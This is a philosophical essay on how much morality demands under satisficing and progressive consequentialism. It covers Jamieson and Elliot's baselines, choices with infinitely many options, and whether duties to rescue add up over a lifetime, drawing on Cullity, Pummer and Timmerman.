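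Jamieson and Elliot's second reason concerns an agent for whom any action would do harm. Suppose the only options are interfering, with a value of 20, and doing nothing, with a value of 40. Since doing nothing cannot improve on itself, they conclude that this version requires the agent to perform whichever action does the least damage, when the agent should obviously do nothing. A simpler reading is that neither option passes, so the agent acts wrongly whatever they do. Both results are bad, but a clause that always permits the best option would avoid them, so the first reason is stronger.

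The third baseline, which Jamieson and Elliot eventually choose, is the value the world would have if the agent did not exist. This world still includes the effects of what the agent has done up to now, so it is not a world in which the agent was never born. It leaves out any special effects of the agent's dying or vanishing, such as a family's grief. If the world without the agent would be worth 40, the results in the example are the same as before. Jamieson and Elliot say that an agent who can't improve on the baseline should do nothing.

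This baseline has a problem when the agent is naturally kind. Suppose she would give efficient help if she followed her inclinations, but she suppresses them and gives small help. The world is still 20 units better than it would be without her, so the rule seems to permit her to do less good than she would have done if she had never thought about morality.

That suggests a fourth baseline, the value of the world if the agent followed her own inclinations. Jamieson and Elliot ask how anyone could know what an agent would do, and whether we should separate moral motives from other inclinations. Their main objection is that the baseline demands a great deal of very good people and hardly anything of bad ones. They compare Mohandas Gandhi, who led nonviolent resistance to British rule in India, with Bernard Madoff, an American financier who ran an enormous investment fraud. If the baseline already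 includes Gandhi's good works, he has to do something even better to exceed it. If it includes the results of Madoff's fraud, he can exceed it with a little common decency.

In the example, an agent inclined to give efficient help has a baseline of 90 and must make the great sacrifice, while an agent inclined to interfere has a baseline of 20 and may do nothing. An agent inclined to make the great sacrifice cannot act rightly even by doing the most good possible, because no option would improve on that baseline. Gandhi might find his extra duties a pleasure, and Madoff might need all his determination to be honest, but as Jamieson and Elliot say, morality would still require much more of Gandhi. Chappell's ceiling avoids this result by requiring more effort from a selfish person than from a caring one.

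Using the inclinations of a typical person would remove the unfairness. But someone would have to decide what we can reasonably expect of a typical person, and Jamieson and Elliot think deciding this would be circular or bring back the arbitrariness they object to in satisficing.

They therefore return to the non-existence baseline and offer two replies about the kind agent. The first is that suppressing her kindness probably takes at least as much effort as acting on it. If efficient help takes her no more effort than small help, the efficiency requirement forbids small help. The second is to accept that she may give small help and to count anything better as supererogatory. The replies complement each other because the first applies if generosity comes easily to her, and if it is hard work despite her inclinations, it is no longer strange that she may do less.

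A more serious problem with the baseline concerns the agent's own welfare, which counts toward the value of an outcome but is absent from a world without the agent. Suppose an agent who does nothing enjoys 5 of the 40 units in the resulting world. Without them, other people would have 35, so the agent improves on the baseline by doing nothing. If the agent's welfare is instead −25 and the total is still 40, other people would have 65 without them. Small help now leaves the world worse than it would be without the agent, so the agent must give at least efficient help. Unhappy people would therefore owe more than happy ones.

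Jamieson and Elliot do not discuss this case, though they note that theories that add up welfare would have different implications from those that average it. A defender could leave the agent's welfare out of the comparison and ask only whether other people are better off. That would solve the problem, but the rule would then treat the agent's welfare differently from everyone else's, which the do-nothing baseline avoids. In most ordinary cases the two baselines lead to the same verdict on what the agent does for others, so the argument for preferring the non-existence baseline is weaker than it looks.

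### Mill on the widening of duty

Jamieson and Elliot also recommend their view because it makes morality a continuing effort. They call maximizing static because it always requires everyone to do what is best, whatever the condition of the world. They say their view requires people to meet higher and higher standards as the world improves.

They find the same thought in John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty*, Mill based his idea of utility on the interests of "man as a progressive being". In *Auguste Comte and Positivism*, he wrote that "the domain of moral duty in an improving society, is always widening". He explained that when a once uncommon virtue becomes common, people start to count it as an obligation, and only a higher degree of it remains meritorious.

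Jamieson and Elliot claim only that Mill sounds like a progressive consequentialist in these passages. Jamieson goes further in an interview with Marshall, in *reason in our dark time*. He says that Bentham and Mill were not maximizers but were committed to improving their societies. Bentham spent much of his life writing constitutions and proposing legal reforms and, Jamieson thinks, was hardly concerned with judging particular acts. But someone can spend their life on reforms and still believe that the right act is the one with the best consequences, since those reforms may be the most good they can do.

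The passage on Comte also describes a different rule from the one Jamieson and Elliot adopt. For Mill, the line between duty and merit depends on what has become common. If most people in a society give small help, giving it is a duty, and if most later give efficient help, the duty grows. Under the non-existence baseline, other people's actions may raise the value the world would have without the agent, but the agent still has to add only the smallest improvement. The requirement becomes harder to meet only if other people have already made all the easy improvements. The world-as-found baseline comes closer to Jamieson and Elliot's claim that standards rise as the world improves, but they reject that baseline.

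Another of Mill's ideas explains the widening better. As Sinnott-Armstrong reports, Mill held that failing to maximize utility is wrong only when the person is liable to punishment for it. Punishing people for a lack of generosity might do little good where hardly anyone is generous, but it might do more once generosity is common. On this reading, people ought to do the most good all along, but how much of it others can hold them to changes. This view is closer to Chappell's use of blame than to a requirement to improve on a baseline.

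Jamieson also distrusts the pursuit of the best because people who pursued it have done enormous damage. His examples are communism and British imperialism, which he thinks was in part a sincere attempt to benefit people the British considered inferior. This is a good reason for caution, but a maximizer can accept it. If trying to create the best possible world usually ends badly, people who want the best results should aim at smaller improvements. The history therefore bears on how people should make decisions more than on which acts are right.

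### Whether the smallest improvement is enough

In the example, the least the agent may do is small help, which adds 20 to the world at a burden of 2. Suppose the agent could also pick up a piece of litter, which adds 1 at a burden of 0.1. No option with as small a burden does more good, so picking up the litter meets both conditions, and the agent doesn't have to do anything more.

The same reasoning applies to Peter Singer's example of a passer-by who could save a child from drowning in a shallow pond, but would get their clothes muddy. If wading in takes more effort than picking up litter beside the path, the rule permits the passer-by to pick up the litter and leave the child to drown.

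The rule is also very demanding when no small improvement is available. In Horton's case of the collapsing building, doing nothing does not improve on the baseline, so the bystander must lose both arms to save the two children. But if there is a piece of litter on the ground, the bystander may pick that up instead. It's hard to believe that the litter could affect whether someone has to give up their arms.

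Both results arise because the rule implicitly sets an effort ceiling. As long as some option improves on the baseline, the two conditions permit exactly the options that Chappell's rule permits when its ceiling is the least effort that would bring any improvement. With a baseline of 40, the ceiling is 2 in the original example and 0.1 once the litter is added. In Horton's case, it is the effort of losing both arms. Chappell sets the ceiling by asking what someone with adequate concern for others would do, whereas under the progressive rule it depends on which small good deeds are available.

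Efficiency does not help when the better option is slightly harder. If each keystroke at his computer takes a little effort, Achilles may type 9 and leave, since that is the most people he can rescue with one keystroke. If 600 million people are poor, eight more keystrokes would have rescued the other 599,999,991.

Slater's method for constructing cases against Chappell's rule also works against the progressive rule. The progressive rule is stricter than Chappell's with a ceiling of zero, because it forbids doing nothing, but it still lets the agent do only a little good when slightly more effort would do a huge amount. The agent may even shoot Bob to stop the trolley rather than throw a sandbag that is slightly less convenient. Jamieson and Elliot's efficiency requirement therefore answers Bradley's objection to satisficing only when the better outcome takes no more effort.

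The rule also gives questionable verdicts about rest. Jamieson and Elliot describe someone who builds houses for the charity Habitat for Humanity six nights a week and watches television on the seventh, and they agree that most people would not criticize this person for taking the night off. If the agent's pleasure counts as an improvement, their rule can permit the night of television, but it can also permit someone to watch television every night. If the pleasure does not count, even the volunteer acts wrongly on the seventh night, unless the rule applies to the week as a whole.

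Jamieson and Elliot expect some readers to find their view too lenient and others to find it too strict. They add that any plausible consequentialist morality may be so strenuous that almost everyone fails to live up to it almost all the time. This claim does not fit their rule, which anyone can satisfy by picking up litter. They may have had more substantial improvements in mind, but the rule as they state it requires only the smallest increase in value.

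One repair is to add the second test from Weber's *When Enough Is Not Enough*, which compares the extra good of a harder option with its extra burden. If picking up the litter adds 1 unit of good for 0.1 units of burden, moving from the litter to efficient help adds 49 units of good for 4.9 units of burden, a ratio of 10. If the test required a ratio of at least 5, the agent could not permissibly stop at the litter. The same test would require the passer-by to save the child in the pond, assuming that a life is worth far more than the trouble of getting muddy. But the requirement to improve on the baseline would contribute little to these verdicts, and someone would have to defend the ratio. Requiring an appreciable improvement would raise the same question, since someone would have to say how large an improvement must be to count.

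## Choices with no best option

In the six-option example, the great sacrifice is the best the agent can do. Any finite list of options has at least one best member if we can rank them all by value. An infinite list may have none, because for every option there may be a better one.

This can happen because values rise without limit. A fairy-tale hero granted an unrestricted wish faces such a choice. In Tucker's version, a genie offers you any degree of well-being, and there is no highest degree. Muñoz, in *Infinite Options, Intransitive Value, and Supererogation*, cites a moral counterpart from Christoph Fehige, in which John can save any whole number of people from starvation by saying that number. John's case resembles that of Achilles at his computer, except that the number of starving people has to be infinite. If it were finite, saying that number would be best.

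Values can also approach a limit that no option reaches. In an example from *God Meets Satan's Apple* (Rubio 2017), someone offers you a blank cheque on an account that holds exactly $77, at a bank that tracks any fraction of a cent. A cheque that would empty the account is void, so you can write any amount below $77, and there is no largest such amount. A simpler series has options numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, where option k is worth 100 − 1/k, so the values 99, 99.5, 99.67 and so on get ever closer to 100.

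When every option is worse than some other option, maximizing consequentialism permits none of them, so the agent acts wrongly whatever they do. Suppose the options form an endless series whose values approach 100 units without reaching it. Choosing the millionth option is wrong under maximizing consequentialism even though it falls short of 100 by only a millionth of a unit.

Some philosophers instead state the rule as a definition, on which an agent's obligation is to pick the best option. If there is no best option, the agent has no obligation. Muñoz describes a dial that can be set to any number from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 or 1 brings disaster, but between them a higher number always brings better results. Since no setting is best, the agent has no obligation under this definition, not even to avoid 0 and 1.

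Vallentyne (2001), in *Infinity in ethics*, concludes that when no option has the most value, morality can require only that people almost maximize value or, more weakly, that they do enough. Even a maximizer may therefore need a threshold for what counts as enough.

### Which thresholds still work

Suppose that every option is equally easy for the agent. We can then apply the earlier rules to an unlimited series, in which option k is worth k, and to the limited series:

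| Rule | Permitted when option k is worth k | Permitted when option k is worth 100 − 1/k |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizing | None | None |
| Fixed level of 99 | k ≥ 99 | All |
| Fixed level of 100 | k ≥ 100 | None |
| 80 percent of the limit | None | All |
| Within a quarter of the range from the limit | None | k ≥ 4 |
| 80th percentile | None | None |
| Chappell's effort ceiling | None | None |
| Weber's two tests | None | None |

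A fixed level always works in the unlimited series, because whatever level we choose, some option reaches it. It can fail in the limited series, even if the rule also counts any option that maximizes as right. Bradley reports Gustaf Arrhenius's point that if the level is 100, no option in the series reaches it and none maximizes, so nothing is right. Rubio's bank account raises the same problem for a level of 77. Lowering the level would solve the problem for this account, but someone could then describe an account with a smaller balance.

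A defender could replace that clause with Vallentyne's weaker demand, so that an agent who can't reach the level must come within some small distance of the limit. That gives a sensible verdict on both the series and the cheque, but it requires choosing the distance as well as the level.

When there is no best option, we can't set the threshold as a share of the best option's value. If the values are bounded, we can instead use a share of their limit, which is the smallest number that no option's value exceeds. For the cheque, the limit is $77, so an 80 percent rule permits any valid cheque for at least $61.60. The unlimited series has no such number, and if we call its limit infinite, every option achieves zero percent of it.

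The percentile rule fails even in the limited series. Infinitely many options are better than option k and only k are not, so no option is in the top fifth. This is true even though all options from the hundredth onwards lie within a hundredth of a unit of one another.

The fixed level and the share of the limit therefore fail in different series. The theory that requires an option to meet only one of these standards gives an answer in both series, but the stricter theory, which requires both, permits no option in the unlimited series.

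Limits on burden do worse, because philosophers who propose them usually add a ban on gratuitous loss. When all the options are equally easy and each has a better alternative, every choice involves a gratuitous loss. Chappell's rule, Weber's first test and the efficiency requirement in Jamieson and Elliot's progressive view then forbid every option. Rogers's principle still permits a choice in the limited series if some option reaches the level it sets, because it lets the agent ignore improvements that are not appreciable. In the unlimited series, every option has an appreciably better alternative, so Rogers's principle forbids them all too.

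Chappell and Weber could reply that, in real choices, saying a longer number takes more time and breath, and John can say only finitely many numbers with a given amount of effort. One of those numbers is the largest, so Chappell's rule determines what he should do. This is a fair answer for practical purposes, but it makes the rule depend on John's physical limits.

When there are infinitely many options, there may also be no least good permissible option. Muñoz imagines another dial, with settings above 0 and up to 1. Setting it to x subjects the agent to x days of serious pain and spares a stranger 2x days of even worse pain. Muñoz thinks the agent may choose any setting, so for every permissible option there is a slightly worse one that is also permissible. If a supererogatory act must be better than the least good permissible option, no setting qualifies, not even 1. Muñoz suggests that,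 at least where the ranking of options contains no cycles, an act need only be better than some permissible alternative. Every setting then counts as supererogatory, even one the agent picks out of selfishness.

### Why stop at this option?

An option may be permissible because it meets the threshold, but that doesn't explain why the agent should stop there when the next option is better and requires no greater sacrifice. According to Tucker, Roy Sorensen holds that when there is no best option, any choice is irrational. Landesman (1995), in *When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?*, likewise thinks that people who want to do as much good as possible face a dilemma when there is always a better option.

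Many philosophers disagree, including John Pollock, David Schmidtz and Slote, who find it obvious that you can rationally ask the genie for some arbitrarily high degree of well-being. Tucker defends them in *Satisficing and Motivated Submaximization (in the Philosophy of Religion)*. He argues that if you want your life to go as well as it can, the best way to pursue that aim is to pick some very high degree, which is better than refusing the offer. A better option exists, but Tucker denies that choosing it would be more appropriate, since there would be a better option than that one too.

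This explains why the hero may stop somewhere, but not how high is high enough. If John says "five", he can't defend himself by pointing out that every number has a successor, because he could just as easily have said "a billion". The lack of a best option excuses him for not doing the best, but not for doing so little. Tucker's phrase "very high" already assumes a threshold, and nothing in the genie's offer indicates where to put it.

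Maximizers can keep their view by calling the situation a dilemma. They can say that nothing guarantees us a right option, and that John could have avoided any particular wrong choice but had to make one. But if John says "a billion" and ends starvation for a billion people, it would be bizarre to blame him. If wrong acts are those that deserve blame, as Chappell suggests, then John did not act wrongly. If "wrong" means only that a better option was available, he did act wrongly, but knowing that is of little use to him, because he needs to know that a billion is better than five. A scalar consequentialist can tell him so without calling either choice right or wrong.

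### Two principles about choice

Philosophers of religion have argued about the same problem because many of them think that any world God could create could have been better. Kraay (2013), in *Can God Satisfice?*, finds that replies to three prominent arguments for atheism share a strategy. They concede that God cannot or need not achieve the best outcome and insist that a good enough outcome is sufficient. Rubio rejects this reply using two principles that apply to human choices as well:

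1. Never choose the worst available option, unless it is the only one.
2. If an option is permissible, it remains permissible when other options are removed.

The second principle is called Sen's α, after the economist Amartya Sen. If we remove everything worse than a given option in the unlimited series, that option becomes the worst one left, so the first principle forbids it. By the second principle, it can't have been permissible before the removal either. The same argument works for every option, so nothing is permissible. Rubio concludes that a believer in God should hold that no moral or rational norms limit which world God may create.

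Rubio considers the principles weak, but together they entail maximizing, in finite choices as well as infinite ones. If there are only two options and one is better, the first principle forbids the worse one. The second then implies that the worse one is also wrong in any larger set that contains both. Anyone who thinks that an agent may give efficient help when the great sacrifice is available therefore already rejects at least one of the principles.

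Rubio defends the first principle by pointing out that the worst option contains the least good and is better than no other option. But in a choice between keeping your money and giving nearly all of it away, keeping it is the option with the worst outcome, and what you would lose by giving is a reason to keep it. The principle is more plausible when the options are equally burdensome, as in the genie's offer. Even then, it conflicts with a fixed level, which permits the worst option whenever every option is above it.

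Rubio also says that comparative thresholds conflict with the second principle. The range and percentile rules do, since removing bad options can make a middling one fail. A rule that requires a percentage of the best value doesn't, because removing options never raises the best value. That rule conflicts with the first principle instead, since it permits the worse option when the only two are worth 90 and 100.

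The second principle can also be used to argue for satisficing. Suppose it is permissible for the hero to ask for a billion units of well-being, although a trillion would be just as easy to ask for. By the second principle, asking for a billion remains permissible when every option except these two is removed. So anyone who accepts the principle and permits even one choice in the unlimited series must permit a gratuitous loss in an ordinary choice between two options.

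Tucker can avoid this conclusion by rejecting the second principle. He justifies stopping at a billion by the lack of a best option, and that justification no longer applies once a trillion is the most the hero can have. This seems reasonable, since a justification can depend on circumstances. But then the genie's offer supports only choices like Mary's, in which a person who wants as much good as possible has a special reason to accept less, and not Suzy's willingness to settle for a billion when she could have a trillion. Rubio draws the same distinction between moderate satisficers, who settle for good enough only when there is no best option, and extreme satisficers, who do so even when there is one.

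### Always waiting for something better

The hero has to make a single wish, but in some cases the agent can put off deciding. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) retells Pollock's 1983 example of a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves forever. On any given day waiting would be better, but someone who always waits never drinks the wine.

Landesman's example of a charitable trust has the same structure, with more at stake. When the trust ends, the income will go to an organization that fights famine and poverty, and the money is expected to grow somewhat faster than those problems do. Suppose it could help 100 people now, and that this number grows by 5 percent with each year of delay. After a century it could help about 13,150. The trustees always have a reason to wait another year, but if they always wait, they help nobody.

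In his entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vallentyne gives a general version of the problem. At the first moment, an agent can produce one unit of value or postpone. At the second moment they can produce two units or postpone, and so on without end, but producing anything ends the opportunity. If a theory requires the best outcome, or nearly the best, the agent must postpone every time and so produces nothing. A fixed threshold of 10 units permits them to stop at the tenth moment, but it also permits them to postpone at every moment, because more than 10 units are always available later.

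Vallentyne proposes applying the threshold to whole strategies, which he thinks is probably the only solution. Stopping at the tenth moment or later is permissible because it produces at least 10 units, while never stopping is impermissible because it produces nothing. He acknowledges that the rightness of an act then depends on the consequences of following a rule, rather than directly on the act's own consequences.

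The agent also has to keep to the strategy. An agent who plans to stop at the tenth moment can, when it comes, postpone stopping to the twentieth, and later to the thirtieth. Each plan is permissible when the agent adopts it, but an agent who keeps postponing may never produce anything.

The same difficulty arises in Satan's Apple, one of six puzzles about infinite decisions in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003). According to the paper, none of the six has a universally accepted solution. In Rubio's moral version, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and promises Eve to free one person from unjust damnation for each piece she takes, but nobody if she takes them all. Taking a billion pieces and stopping would free a billion people. But if she considers each piece separately, taking it is always better than leaving it, so she takes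 the whole apple and frees no one.

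## Judging single acts or whole lives

Vallentyne advises an agent who can always postpone to apply the threshold to whole strategies instead of single acts. The same choice of unit arises in ordinary life, where people make one limited decision after another. Jamieson and Elliot treat the choice of unit as a separate element of any consequentialist theory, because the theory's requirement could apply to single acts, rules or entire lives. A threshold of 90 percent can permit an act under one choice of unit and forbid it under another.

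### How shortfalls add up

Suppose a trustee manages a fund that will buy medicine in ten years, and every year she wastes a tenth of what remains. Each decision secures 90 percent of the best outcome still attainable, so a rule that requires each act to secure at least 90 percent permits all ten. But each decision also lowers the best outcome attainable afterwards. If that outcome is worth 100 at the start, it is worth 90 after one year, 81 after two and about 35 after ten (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

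If the rule applied to the ten years as a whole, the trustee would have to preserve 90 of the original 100. She could do that by keeping nearly 99 percent every year, or by wasting a tenth once and nothing afterwards. The act-by-act rule lets her waste another tenth each year.

The losses compound only because the decisions depend on one another. If the trustee had ten separate funds of equal size and wasted a tenth of each, she would preserve 90 percent of the total, and both versions of the rule would permit it. If she instead ran nine funds perfectly and wasted all of the tenth, she would still preserve 90 percent of the total, but her treatment of the tenth fund would fail the act-by-act rule. So neither version is always stricter. With limits on burden, judging acts one at a time tends to demand more, as the ten acts of efficient help showed.

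A lifetime requirement has its own problem, which is that people can meet it early and then owe nothing more. Someone who earns $50,000 a year from the age of twenty to sixty and must give away a tenth of the total owes $200,000. If they give $10,000 a year, they reach the quota at forty. Suppose that at forty-one they pass a child drowning in a shallow pond. If the quota is all that morality requires, they are permitted to leave the child to drown.

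Hurka objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that, under any limit on the total sacrifice that morality can require, someone who had already given enough would not have to spend even $1 to save a child. In *Give Till It Hurts?* (2009), Noggle notes that several philosophers who want morality's demands to be moderate have adopted such a limit, but considers the approach flawed.

### The thousand-and-first person

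Garrett Cullity distinguishes two ways of working out how much people owe. An *iterative* approach judges each further sacrifice on its own, as if the person now in need were the first. An *aggregative* approach also counts the sacrifices the agent has already made. In a review of Cullity's *The Moral Demands of Affluence*, Brand-Ballard says that Cullity builds a powerful case for the iterative approach before rejecting it.

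Cullity argues that a kind person helps someone because that person needs it, and having helped others does not reduce that need. It is therefore hard to see how past help could excuse a refusal now. He adds that an aggregative approach seems to consider what the agent owes to everyone in need as a group, which ignores each individual's claim. Koltonski, in *But I've Got My Own Life to Live*, quotes Cullity's conclusion that the thousand-and-first person has the same claim as the first.

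This leads to what Cullity calls the Extreme Demand, which requires you to keep giving time and money until there are no more lives to save, or until your share of the cost of saving one more life would by itself be a large enough sacrifice to excuse you. Giving up a film or a dinner out is never that large a sacrifice, so you would have practically no time or money left for your own fulfilment.

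The worry about lumping people together seems weaker than the point about need. Many people need help, but the costs all fall on one agent, and adding up one person's costs doesn't treat the others as a single mass.

Cullity also describes a "nightmare scenario" in which, wherever you go, you meet people whose lives you could save by making a small sacrifice. He finds it more attractive to say that you may spend your mornings saving them and your afternoons living your own life. His next argument doesn't depend on this intuition. Friendships, careers and personal projects all involve partiality, and the Extreme Demand implies that it is wrong to live a life devoted to them. But Cullity argues that if it is wrong for you to have something, your interest in having it can't be a good reason for requiring me to help you get it. For example, I shouldn't help a gangster fix his jammed gun. The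 Extreme Demand would therefore imply that nobody has a duty to make a small effort to reunite a long-parted family, which Cullity finds absurd. It would also undermine the duty to rescue a drowning person, since much of what that person stands to lose is a life of friendships and projects.

Brand-Ballard answers with an analogy. You drop a bag of diamonds in a river, and I could easily retrieve it, but you stole most of the diamonds and own only a few. Perhaps I shouldn't retrieve the bag, but your interest in your own diamonds still counts in favour of doing so. Similarly, a drowning person's friendships can count in favour of rescue even if that person ought to have spent less time on them. Letting the person drown would not free any resources for people in greater need. On Brand-Ballard's view, it follows at most that a rescuer who cannot save everyone should save more altruistic victims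 first.

This reply seems right, and consequentialists have a further reason to accept it, because they count a person's happiness as good whether or not the person ought to be pursuing it. Koltonski raises a different doubt. Even if people are entitled to live their own lives, it doesn't follow that their duty to help is smaller. The duty may really be that demanding, and unjust institutions that cause the need also wrong the affluent person whose life the duty takes over. This explains why the demand seems unfair but doesn't lower it, so it doesn't help someone decide whether they may take an afternoon off.

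Cullity's own conclusion is less lenient than a cap. He thinks it is reasonable to have a policy of helping that leaves room for friendships and projects. The agent's excuse for refusing the next person is that this policy is reasonable, rather than that they have done good deeds in the past. His chapter *Requirement* (2004) describes this view as not puritanical but still demanding, because it leaves many kinds of personal spending unjustified.

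### Lisa's ponds

The usual argument for extreme demands begins with Singer's drowning child. Timmerman, in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown* (2015), points out that readers assume such an emergency happens once. He therefore describes a woman, Unlucky Lisa, whose emergencies recur. Hackers are taking $200 from her bank account every five minutes and will continue until she goes to the bank in person. On the way she finds hundreds of ponds, each with a drowning child, and saving one takes five minutes. When she enters the bank, all the remaining children drown. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life.

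Singer's principle is that you must prevent something bad if you can do so without giving up anything nearly as important. It requires Lisa to give up her house, her car and her books, and never replace them. Timmerman thinks she may stop the hackers early enough to go to the theatre at least once in the next eighty years. One permissible visit is enough to refute the principle, because an evening at the theatre is not nearly as important as a child's life.

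Timmerman, who calls himself a commonsense consequentialist, doesn't expect impartial consequentialists to agree. He argues that Singer's example was meant to persuade people who aren't already consequentialists, and that anyone who dismisses the intuition about Lisa as unreliable must also dismiss the intuition about the single pond.

If Lisa may go to the theatre, the reason must include everything else she has given up. Pleasures become more precious when people have gone without them, and Weber makes a similar point about money. But this isn't enough for an act-by-act rule to permit the visit, because even after forty years without a play, one evening matters less than a child's life.

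The case leaves open whether to add up Lisa's sacrifices over a day, a year or a lifetime, and how many children she must save. Timmerman is inclined to think she must save a great many, though far fewer than Singer's principle requires. He concludes that people should give to aid agencies whatever they would have to sacrifice in her position.

### When to help

Theron Pummer's book *The Rules of Rescue* (2023) is about when people must help others. He says philosophers have neglected this and focused on how much people must help. In *When can you refuse to rescue?* (2022), he considers a requirement that people spend roughly 10 percent of their lifetime money and time on helping distant strangers. It would be odd if this required them to do nothing else in early adulthood until they reached the total. Perhaps, then, they may refuse on any occasion as long as they can still give 10 percent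 later.

That is too lax, because the person who earns $50,000 a year could give nothing until fifty-six and still reach $200,000 by giving away their last four salaries. Pummer suggests that you may refuse to make a sacrifice now if you reasonably expect that your lifetime sacrifices in helping others will have been great enough. Someone who doubts that they will help later can't use this excuse, and a decent person with that doubt would help now.

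Pummer acknowledges that this may still ask too little of people who give early. Someone who does more than a lifetime's duty in their twenties could apparently permissibly spend the rest of their life at leisure.

Hurka explains why Weber's kind of rule does not solve the problem simply by applying to longer periods. If each act must do at least ten times as much good as it costs the agent, the whole series of such acts also does at least ten times as much good as it costs. The ratio never gives the agent a reason to stop. Hurka attributes to Pummer a different solution, in which the required ratio rises with the total that the agent has sacrificed or will sacrifice. (Chappell allows that past acts may affect the effort ceiling too, but doesn't develop the idea.)

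Suppose the required ratio starts at 5 and rises by 1 for every 10 units of burden the agent has already borne. In the six-option example, moving from doing nothing to efficient help has a ratio of 10. An agent who faces this choice repeatedly must help eleven times. By then they have borne 55 units of burden and the required ratio is 10.5, so they may do nothing. But they must still save a child if the rescue would do 100 units of good for 1 unit of burden. Someone who met only such children could stop after saving 951.

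A rising ratio therefore handles the case of the child at forty-one much better than a cap does, without a separate rule for emergencies. Hurka wants to add that, however much people have already sacrificed, they must always save a life when the further sacrifice is minimal, such as dirtying their clothes. But he also says that nobody has to keep saving children from hundreds of ponds. These claims are consistent only if the later rescues require a greater sacrifice than dirty clothes, for instance because they leave the rescuer no time for anything else. If every rescue required only a trivial sacrifice, Hurka's addition would bring back the iterative approach.

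Pummer describes all this in terms of reasons that require people to help and reasons that permit them not to. He hopes this framework lets him avoid controversial commitments in moral theory, but in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, Sinclair doubts that it does.

### Emergencies and pledges

Another solution is to combine a budget for ordinary giving with a separate duty to rescue people in emergencies. Hurka reports a case that supports separating the two. On your way to make an urgent donation that will save two lives, you pass one drowning child. Many people think you must stop, but consequentialists can't comfortably appeal to that judgment, because the donation would save one more life.

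Pummer's examples challenge the separation from the other side. If you could save someone drowning thousands of miles away by pressing a button that drops a lifebuoy beside them, you would have to press it, even at significant sacrifice. According to a 2024 review of *The Rules of Rescue* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Pummer argues that distance, salience and the presence of other people who could help make no moral difference. But he admits that telling a drowning stranger "I already give enough" seems worse than refusing another appeal from a charity, and asks whether that intuition is defensible. One possible defence is Chappell's point that ignoring a need right in front of you shows less concern.

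Even if the defence works, the emergency duty needs a limit of its own. Lisa faces emergencies every day, so an unlimited duty of rescue would leave her as badly off as the Extreme Demand does.

Many people already follow a simple budget. Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages effective giving, asks members to pledge at least 10 percent of their income. Compared with a lifetime quota, a yearly pledge prevents long postponement and early retirement from giving, but it allows no credit for earlier generosity. The rules disagree about the donor who has given $200,000 by the age of forty:

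| Rule | Give $5,000 to charity at forty-one | Save a drowning child for $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each sacrifice alone | Required if it does enough good | Required |
| 10 percent of each year's income | Required | Optional once the year's share is paid |
| 10 percent of lifetime income | Optional | Optional |
| Lifetime budget plus emergency duty | Optional | Required |
| Ratio that rises with past sacrifice | Depends on the ratio | Required |

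A fixed percentage also needs a defence. It might represent a fair share, the amount each person would owe if everybody contributed. Liam Murphy defends a duty of this kind. But if two people could save a life for $10 each and one refuses, Murphy's view doesn't require the other to pay the full $20. Cullity replies that when some people drop out, the rest must divide the remaining work among themselves. Because so few people give, each fair share then grows until it matches the Extreme Demand.

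Another defence is that people will keep a modest rule and ignore a severe one, so the modest rule does more good. Even a maximizer could recommend a pledge to give 10 percent for that reason, while denying that members who give only that much have done all they should. Making the pledge gives people a reason to keep it, but it doesn't show that 10 percent was all they owed.

### Earlier failures and earlier gifts

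If past sacrifices can reduce what someone owes, past selfishness might increase it. In *The Implications of Failing to Assist*, Barry and Øverland (2014) examine the simplest case, in which the agent has already failed to help the same person. Bill sees a child in a river. He is obliged to sacrifice up to 10 units to save her, but throwing a float would require a sacrifice of only 1. He doesn't bother. The river then carries her into rough water, where rescuing her would require a sacrifice of 15. A bystander who had just arrived could refuse, but Barry and Øverland argue that Bill can't, because he is partly responsible for her being in such danger.

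They consider adding the 9 units that Bill should have been willing to bear, but didn't, to the original 10, so that he would then have to bear up to 19. They reject this formula as too crude. If the first rescue would have required him to bear the full 10, the formula adds nothing, although his failure should surely count. If he could have saved her by pressing a button within reach, they think he should later have to bear far more than 19.

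Bill is responsible for the child's danger but not for that of strangers he meets years later. Hurka suggests that earlier failures can matter in those later cases too. Someone who has repeatedly and wrongly favoured themselves might have to help when the benefit to others is only nine times their own loss, although other people could refuse if it were less than ten times. He thinks this may be why people who have worked mostly for themselves feel a need to "give back" when they retire. But he adds that no amount of past selfishness could oblige someone to die to save two strangers.

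A rule that counts only the total sacrificed cannot fully capture this idea. Someone who refused a hundred chances to help and someone who never had any have both sacrificed nothing, so the rule treats them alike. To treat them differently, it would also have to count past wrongs.

Past generosity raises a similar question about what to record. Barry and Øverland think that a bystander who tries to save the child and fails should get some credit for the sacrifice, which suggests counting sacrifice instead of results. But an agent who gives wasteful help bears the same burden as one who gives efficient help, so they would use up a lifetime budget just as quickly while doing 30 units of good each time instead of 50. If efficient help could have achieved those 30 units for a burden of 3, it seems fairer to credit the wasteful giver with 3 than with the 5 they bore. An honest attempt that failed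 through bad luck could still earn full credit.

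## Whether every cutoff is arbitrary

Every rule that lets an agent do less than the best needs a number from somewhere, whether it is 10 percent of a lifetime's income or 5 units of good for each unit of burden. Critics call these numbers arbitrary, but they have at least four different complaints in mind:

- Nothing favours the chosen number over its neighbours. This is what Jamieson and Elliot mean when they ask why an agent must achieve 20 percent of the best and not 19.9 percent.
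- A tiny difference in value can turn a wrong act into a right one.
- Outcomes differ only by degrees, so a theory built on them has no source for a division of acts into two classes. Norcross presses this complaint.
- If the threshold differs from one situation to another, something has to determine how it varies. Bradley presses this one.

Answering one complaint may leave the others unanswered. For example, if the threshold is 80 in every choice, nobody has to explain how it varies. But its defender still has to explain why it isn't 79, why an option worth 79.9 is wrong, and why there is a threshold at all.

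### Natural points and sudden jumps

Jamieson and Elliot's own proposal avoids only the objection that any chosen number is arbitrary. They regard improvement and the maximum as natural criteria, so nobody has to pick a number. But their rule requires an agent to add only the smallest increment of value that anyone can realize, so a difference of that size is enough to change an act from wrong to right.

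A moral line also needs more justification than a natural point on a scale. Half of the best is a less peculiar share than 20 percent, and a rule that forbids only the worst option uses one end of the scale, just as maximizing uses the other, but neither fact is a reason to require half or to forbid only the worst. The maximum has more in its favour, since consequentialists agree that people have most reason to choose the best option. But Chappell finds it unclear what maximizers add when they say that the best option is also obligatory.

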